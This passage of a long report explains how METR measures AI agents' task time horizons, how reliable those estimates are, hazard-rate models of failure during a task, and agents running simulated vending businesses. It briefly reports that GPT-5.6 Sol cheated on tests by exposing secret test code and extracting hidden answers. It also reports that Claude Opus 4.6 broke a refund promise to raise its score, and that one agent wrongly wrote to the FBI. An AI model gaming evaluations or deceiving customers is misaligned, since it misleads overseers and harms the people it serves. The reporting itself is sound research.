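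| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Kwa and colleagues take the drop from 12 runs with repeated actions to 2 as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. They also give examples from models released between these two. GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash in a program, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet damaged a file through several bad edits, then rewrote the whole file and solved the problem.

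The comparison has two weaknesses. Because o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, which may explain why it abandoned half of them. The two models also ran in different harnesses. At each step, GPT-4's harness carried out the one command the model proposed, while o1's had the model propose and score six, then carried out the best. That alone could make an agent less likely to repeat a failed command, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model.

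Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, either with a nonsensical answer or with one it hadn't checked. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they tested struggled on tasks without clear feedback, such as a test that shows whether an answer is right. The agents also tended to assume they already knew what to do. In a task that involved an unfamiliar programming interface, they typically guessed at its commands and read the manual, a local file, only after getting an error message. Zhao and colleagues found that models from 2025 also acted on unchecked assumptions, and that this was their most common cause of failure.

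## How task time horizons are measured and where they stand

Kwa and colleagues compared those failures as part of a larger effort to measure how long a task AI agents can complete and how fast that length is growing. People now share their well-known chart of 50% time horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, a habit that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises. The way METR calculates the horizon makes it a narrower measure than that.

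### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, and its original suite had 170. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks include making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about 8 hours.

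The length of each task is based on how long people take to complete it. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This keeps one slow person from dominating the estimate.

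Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length, although nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein agreed that a qualified person's failure is a sign of a harder task, but thought METR would need more people per task to make good use of such failures. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

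Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. Every run counts as a success or a failure, and if a task has a numerical score, the agent succeeds by reaching a threshold that represents human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. The 80% horizon, where the same curve reaches 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β).

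The curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow an agent through any one of them. Human time is also only a rough stand-in for the number of steps. Rein told Filan that the number of actions a task requires is one way to think about what METR wants to capture, but that it is hard to define precisely. One of the longest tasks, an attack on a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, takes hours mostly because it requires expertise.

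### From an hour to more than a day

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original suite |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 1 hour | Original suite |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
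| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

The first version of the chart showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. By the end of 2025, the best agents failed few of the tasks. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates.

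On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central number literally. Of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

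The interval is so wide because locating the point where an agent's success rate falls to 50% requires data on both sides of it. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks at least sometimes, that point is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

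Kinniment and colleagues therefore built harder tasks for the update of 20 November 2026. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling about every four months, but the tasks changed in between, so the two horizons are not quite comparable.

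In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that it would be over 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite. The November measurement is much closer to the January forecast, but the new tasks are harder. The earlier suite might have given a higher number, if it could have given one at all.

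Cotra also doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful at lengths of several weeks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month-long software project is easier to split, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If that holds, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that never gets written down, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough to do without it might itself take two months.

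### Half the time, four times in five, and 99 in 100

Success half the time is a low standard for most work. In August 2025, METR reported that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3, according to a summary in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These values come from the original suite and predate the correction, but the size of the gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both grew at almost the same rate. With a doubling time of seven months, 80% horizons would take 14 to 18 months to reach the current 50% horizons.

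The gap between the two horizons is large because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a curve on which it completes 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, so it would often fail tasks well within its horizon and complete tasks far beyond it.

The 80% horizon isn't measured separately, as METR acknowledges in its note on the method's limitations. Two numbers, h and β, describe the whole curve, so a change at one end moves the other. If a new model starts solving a few very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse at short tasks. METR calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought and thinks a more flexible curve would be better.

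METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Extending GPT-5's curve that far would give about half a minute, but there is little reason to trust the curve there. To measure such a horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. It would also need nearly all of its tasks to be sound, because three broken tasks in a suite of 228 are enough to keep a perfect agent below 99%. Faults are common enough for this to matter. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

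METR expects the 99% horizon, the length of task that agents can complete 99 times in 100, to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two follow similar trends. Its actual length has not been measured, though people who want to leave an agent unsupervised usually need to know how long a task it can complete at about that success rate.

### Tasks that an agent always or never solves

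A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon. The model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

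If every run were a coin toss, eight runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail about once in 128 tasks. For GPT-5, this happened on about two tasks in three. Most of the variation in its success therefore comes from differences between tasks of the same length, rather than from luck within a run. Kwa and colleagues found that different models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

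Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if each attempt's success were independent. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each attempt at the tasks in the mixed third, and a perfect checker picks out any correct attempt, three attempts would solve 63% of all the tasks. They would solve 88% if every attempt at every task had an independent even chance. Ten attempts would solve 67%, compared with 99.9%. More attempts won't solve the tasks that the agent always fails, and switching to another model of similar ability may not help much either, because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

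It also weakens horizons as evidence about compounding. In the simplest model of compounding, a run fails because one of its many steps happened to go wrong, so another run of the same task might well succeed. When an agent fails a task every time, it more likely lacks something the task needs, or the task leads it into the same mistake each time. The success rate at a given length then depends mainly on how many tasks of that length are like this.

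Even tasks in the reliable third may have a failure rate that would be unacceptable in, say, a payroll system. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would still succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time.

### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with a program that scores the result, whereas most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 aspects of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to shorten the time horizon without slowing its growth. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of running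 an automatic test.

The task lengths come from people who were new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues timed different groups on real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a maintainer might finish an "eight-hour" task in about 30 to 90 minutes. The agents' success rates on these changes fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't be expected to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

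The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein told Filan that METR chose these fields because the skills matter most for the risks it studies, AI developers concentrate on them, and programs can check the results. Rein agreed that horizons measured there overstate what agents can do elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

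Agents do worse where success depends on judgment and feedback is slow. The November update included such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But nobody has estimated a time horizon for this kind of work, and Matt Putz of METR expects its trends to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has reported a similar gap on the work its employees assign to models.

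The gap may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. It's harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. The tasks that METR can score most easily may therefore be the ones on which training helps most.

### Which results survive the checks

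Time horizon estimates depend on measurements of how long tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating these times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a task that defeats some qualified people is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

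ErnestScribbler could not test for one other possible bias, that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of the best recent models would be too low. The doubling time could also change.

Random errors in task lengths also make the fitted curve too flat, because they blur the difference between short and long tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. This would shrink a fivefold gap between the two to about threefold. However, METR could not rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon as small as zero or as large as 60%.

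*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a correction in the opposite direction. It adds variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length to the statistical model, and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Hard tasks at a given length lower the 80% horizon more than easy ones raise it. GPT-5's results make this plausible, because an agent that never solves a third of the tasks at some length can't reach 80% there, however reliable it is on the others. METR's 80% horizons could therefore be anywhere from slightly too short to about ten times too long, which makes them a poor basis for deciding what to trust an agent with. The paper also finds that the correction changes forecasts of future AI progress by at most about a year, because it lowers all the horizons together.

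Another weakness is the small number of tasks near an agent's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. The larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, didn't solve this problem. Switching to it raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. GPT-5's new estimate is still within its original confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, but the GPT-4 version's is just below its original interval.

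Cheating has also made time horizon estimates less certain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends heavily on how many such runs METR detects and how it counts them.

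These checks cast less doubt on the growth of the horizon than on any single value. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors in the tasks tend to shift the horizons of all models in the same direction, which leaves the slope of the trend nearly unchanged. The doubling time still depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days on the January 2026 suite and 165 on the original. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, though this may be partly because annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

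Exponential growth fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR sees no sign of a slowdown. The data so far aren't enough to predict where growth would level off, if it does, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

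## What horizon curves can say about the failure rate during a task

METR's curve gives an agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. If it also gave the chance that an agent has not yet failed after each hour of a single long run, it would show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work, and it would predict their success on tasks longer or shorter than those METR can test.

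The failure rate during a task is a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of the task given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest possibility, a constant hazard rate. According to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent is as likely to fail in the next minute of a task when it has just begun as when it is hours in. Minutes here are minutes of human work, whatever the agent's own speed. The chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material:

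success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. This is the formula (1 − e)ⁿ with length measured in human minutes instead of steps.

Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

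Ord drew the exponential curve, which has one parameter per agent, over METR's plots for six agents. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two, though Ord did not formally compare them.

A chain of subtasks would produce a constant hazard if failing any one of them failed the whole task. Ord therefore took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". That inference is weak because an agent that immediately repairs most of its errors also has a constant, though lower, hazard.

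People seemed to follow a different curve. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant half-life of 1.5 hours, they would succeed well under 1% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6%, because it halves the rate each time the length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the same pattern could arise because the data combine people of different abilities.

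### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a second number, the shape k:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and falls if k is below 1. At a k of 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the work done so far doubles. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and interpreted this as the hazard falling during a task.

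Ord then withdrew the claim of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have settled the matter, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape had also hardly changed as models improved, which means that progress had come from a lower hazard at every point in a task. Of two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones.

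METR's own curve is a third candidate, which statisticians call log-logistic:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is METR's formula from the previous section, rewritten without logarithms. The hazard falls throughout if the slope β is 1 or less, and first rises and then falls if β is above 1. Ord reports that this curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull.

### One horizon, three curves

The best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The table applies the three curves to such a model and includes its chance of success on a 160-hour task, which is four weeks of full-time work for a person. The shape of 0.6 is Ord's typical value for AI agents. The slope of 0.8 is typical of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's January 2026 suite.

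| Curve | 1 hour | 8 hours | 27 hours | 160 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 97% | 81% | 50% | 2% | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 91% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 93% | 73% | 50% | 19% | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes |

For tasks between one and 27 hours long, the Weibull and log-logistic curves never differ by more than about two percentage points. No task in METR's January suite is longer than 30 hours, so its results can hardly show which curve is right. The choice of curve matters a great deal outside that range. The model completes a month-long task about one time in 60 on the exponential curve and one time in five on the log-logistic.

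The horizon is also uncertain. METR says its error bars have historically covered about a factor of two in each direction. On the log-logistic curve, that uncertainty alone would put the chance of completing the month-long task between 12% and 30%.

The 99% horizons matter more for deciding what to leave an agent to do alone, and they are even less certain. Ord's Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. The gap in the table is only fourfold because the table uses round values instead of two curves fitted to the same results. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

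The choice of curve also affects how long the 99% horizon will take to reach 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, it will take about 22 months on the exponential curve, 30 on the log-logistic and 37 on the Weibull.

METR tested how much its estimates depend on the choice of curve. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on such tasks flatten the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

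METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, reasoning that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. This curve predicted results left out of the fit about as well as the ordinary curve did. In the 27-hour example, such a cap would cut the log-logistic 99% horizon from five minutes to about two, and no task would be short enough for the agent to succeed 99.9% of the time.

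Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty at short lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty rises fairly steadily overall but barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

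Two of the three 99% horizons in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent's success rate is almost the same on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a tiny change in that rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the log-logistic curve, but mostly for older models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two kinds of curve are nearly the same.

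### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The survival reading has a deeper problem, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. METR's curve combines tasks that vary in difficulty even when they are the same length, which can make a constant hazard look as if it falls.

Suppose an agent's hazard stays constant during each task. At each task length, half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The last column extrapolates from the one-hour result, assuming the same constant hazard for all tasks.

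| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 16 hours | Almost 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

The agent's hazard stays constant during each task, but the column for all tasks makes its failure rate appear to fall from 29% in the first hour to about 8% per hour between hours 8 and 16. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its successes at long lengths come almost entirely from easy ones. A Weibull curve through the first and last points would have a shape parameter of about 0.65, within the range Hamilton found for leading models.

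Variation in difficulty also affects the 80% horizon, and statisticians disagree about how much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* defines the horizon in two ways. The first is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The second, which is shorter, is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimates 21 minutes for the first and under one minute for the second, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

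Jonas Moss originally wrote in the post that METR measures the first kind. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to every task at each length, including the unusually hard ones, so its estimate is closer to the second kind. Moss accepted that his original description was wrong but doubted that METR's number matches either definition.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model, also for tasks picked at random. It gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, while Moss's were about a tenth as long. Barry suspected that Moss had treated errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. This makes Moss's tenfold correction doubtful, but two careful models of the same quantity still disagree by roughly a factor of twenty. Estimates of 99% horizons are likely to be even less reliable.

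### What a single attempt per task cannot show

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves the claim in Ord's footnote. (This Zhao was not on the team that studied failed runs on Terminal-Bench.) Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the rates differ enough between tasks. The same is true of any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, so Hamilton's result doesn't show that the hazard falls during a task.

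The curve is also compatible with a rising hazard. In the sharpest possible rise, each task has its own breaking point, and the agent always succeeds if the task is shorter than that and always fails if it is longer. The overall success rate at a given length is then the share of tasks whose breaking point is beyond that length. If the breaking points vary widely, this share declines slowly, and the curve looks like Hamilton's.

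Zhao proves that, in a standard model of varying difficulty, the fitted shape or slope is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is consistent with a true shape of 0.6, 1 or 2. Testing more tasks would not narrow this range, because the limit holds even for a perfectly measured curve.

### Running the same task twice

Running each task more than once adds information that the curve lacks. If an agent succeeds at a particular task with probability p, it succeeds twice in a row with probability p². Under a constant hazard, p² is also its chance of succeeding once at a task that is equally hard per minute but twice as long. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two attempts at a two-hour task both succeed 38% of the time, the same rate as one attempt at a four-hour task.

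If the hazard rises during a task, two successes match one success on a task less than twice as long, because the extra length is riskier than the length before it. If the hazard falls, the matching task is more than twice as long. Zhao measures this distance in doublings, which the rest of this section calls the shift d:

chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2ᵈ × t

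The hazard is constant if the shift is 1, rising if it is below 1, and falling if it is above 1.

Like GPT-5, other models tend to either pass all their attempts at a task or fail all of them. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from τ-bench, a test that includes retail customer service, where GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts in 25% of cases. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time.

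Zhao applied the test to METR's public data for the original suite and for Time Horizon 1.1. The two share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Zhao estimated a shift and a 95% interval for each model, and repeated the analysis with different subsets of tasks and runs. In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no interval lay entirely above 1. The data therefore provide no evidence of a falling hazard, though Zhao notes that one is still possible.

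For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table shows the number of these intervals in four of the analyses.

| Runs and tasks included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with lengths measured on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
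| Only tasks with estimated lengths | Too little data | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 on the original suite, the shift was 0.30 when Zhao compared runs from different batches. GPT-5 was therefore about as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a 74-minute task. Under a constant hazard, the longer task would have been two hours long.

Results from the newer suite depend heavily on the source of the task lengths. Across the models Zhao could analyse, the median shift was 0.78 on tasks that people had timed and 0.98 on tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had estimated. The second figure is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. The two groups differ in both the kinds of tasks and the amount of measurement error, and Zhao could not tell which caused the difference. Restricting the analysis to one group also leaves fewer tasks, which widens the intervals.

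### Assumptions behind the rising hazard

The test relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that repeated attempts at a task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. Runs launched together might all fail because of the same server problem, which would make them look more consistent and make the hazard appear to rise, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. A direct check found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but simulations showed that the check would usually miss a modest amount.

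The mix of difficulty must also be the same at every task length. The shift changes if long tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, or are harder per hour. The choice of which tasks to repeat also affects the measured shift. In one of Zhao's calculations, rerunning the harder long tasks more often made a true shift of 1 look like 1.14. In another, a different selection rule made it look like 1.73.

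Errors in human times can have the opposite effect. If measured times scatter randomly around the true ones, the shift looks larger than it is, which hides a rising hazard. After an approximate correction, the median shift for the strongest models fell from 0.39 to 0.34 on the original suite and from 0.52 to 0.43 on Time Horizon 1.1. Another kind of error would make this correction too large, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which kind is present.

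The most important assumption is that a long task is like a short task that continues, so that an eight-hour task begins like a one-hour task, goes on like a two-hour task, and so on. METR's data can't test this because they contain each task at only one length.

Without that assumption, the shifts could also be low because difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. If a long task mainly requires expertise, an agent either has it and succeeds every time or lacks it and always fails. The shift will then be low even though no errors have built up during any run. Zhao concludes that METR's data are consistent with both explanations and that no further statistical analysis of the data can distinguish between them.

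### The same task at several lengths

Telling the explanations apart requires observing one task at several lengths. Comparing different tasks can give the opposite of the right answer. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents on the same task, the link between long runs and failure reversed.

Some experiments have varied task length more directly. Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals and found that errors became more frequent in models that answered without reasoning. Serval found a similar rise and attributed most of it to the task getting harder. The steps in both experiments were much simpler than those in real work.

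*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task at several lengths, and reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This doesn't establish a rising hazard, because the average seems to include steps after an agent's first mistake. Mittal says that agents rarely recovered, so accuracy would fall even under a constant hazard as more runs went wrong. The study's projections also don't follow from its formula. It predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from a per-step success rate of 61%, but the formula gives 2%.

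The HORIZON benchmark by Wang and colleagues comes closer, because it lengthens realistic tasks. It also measures length by the fewest actions that could complete the task, so an agent's detours don't add to the length. But each level includes all the tasks from the level below plus new, longer ones, so its success rate still mixes tasks of different lengths and difficulties.

Zhao proposes running an agent many times on nested versions of the same task, each stopping at a later point. For example, researchers could take an eight-hour task and write tests for what should be finished after one, two, four and eight hours of human work. The agent would start every attempt from the beginning. The table shows the success rates to expect if the agent completes the four-hour version half the time.

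| Hazard within the task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (shape 0.6) | 74% | 63% | 50% | 35% |
| Constant | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Rising (shape 2) | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% |

A hundred runs of each version would easily distinguish a rising hazard of this size from a constant one. Distinguishing a falling hazard from a constant one would take more runs, or several tasks. Because the task is the same throughout, differences in difficulty between tasks could not produce the pattern.

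A rising hazard could still have two causes. Something in the agent's own history may be harming its work, such as a long prompt or an earlier mistake that the tests missed, or the later hours of the task may be harder than the early ones. To distinguish these, researchers could start some runs at the four-hour point with correct work in place and a clean history, then compare them with runs in which the agent reached that point correctly by itself. If the fresh runs succeed more often, the agent's history is causing failures. If both groups fail equally often, the second half of the task is probably harder. Zhao also suggests planting errors in some runs to measure how often the agent recovers from a mistake and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

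## Agents observed in simulated businesses and at work

Unlike METR's tasks, which have a defined end and a program that scores the result, running a shop has no natural end, and an employer often has no test for whether an agent has done a job well. Observing agents in such work reveals failures that short, scored tasks miss, but the causes are harder to identify.

### A simulated vending machine

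Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices, and sends a helper to fill the machine and collect the cash. Its score is its net worth at the end. The decisions are simple and don't get much harder over time, but as Wang and colleagues note, a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The model sees only the most recent part of that history, though it can keep notes.

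Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original study, finishing with about $2,200 on average over five runs. A person who played once reached $844. The model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that derailed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and repeated loops.

In one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs, the agent assumed an order had arrived as soon as the delivery date came. It sent the helper to fill the machine, but the goods weren't there yet. Waiting and checking the stock again would have solved the problem. Instead, the agent decided the business had failed and tried to close it, which the simulation doesn't allow. When it kept being charged the daily fee, the agent took this for a crime and wrote to the FBI.

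The original study found that models rarely recovered from these loops. It also found no clear link between when a run broke down and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

In Vending-Bench, the same model under the same conditions made a good profit in some runs and collapsed in others. A small chance of a serious error at each step, with little chance of recovery, would produce this pattern. These results are better evidence of compounding than METR's, because a model tends to either pass every attempt at a METR task or fail every attempt.

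A second version of the benchmark lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,000 for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. The leading models could by then keep the business going for a year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly eight times Opus 4.6's average. The score counts only money, so Opus 4.6 helped its score when it promised one customer a refund and then decided not to send it.

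### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a similar test with real goods in 2025, called Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Employees sent Claude requests over the company's chat system.

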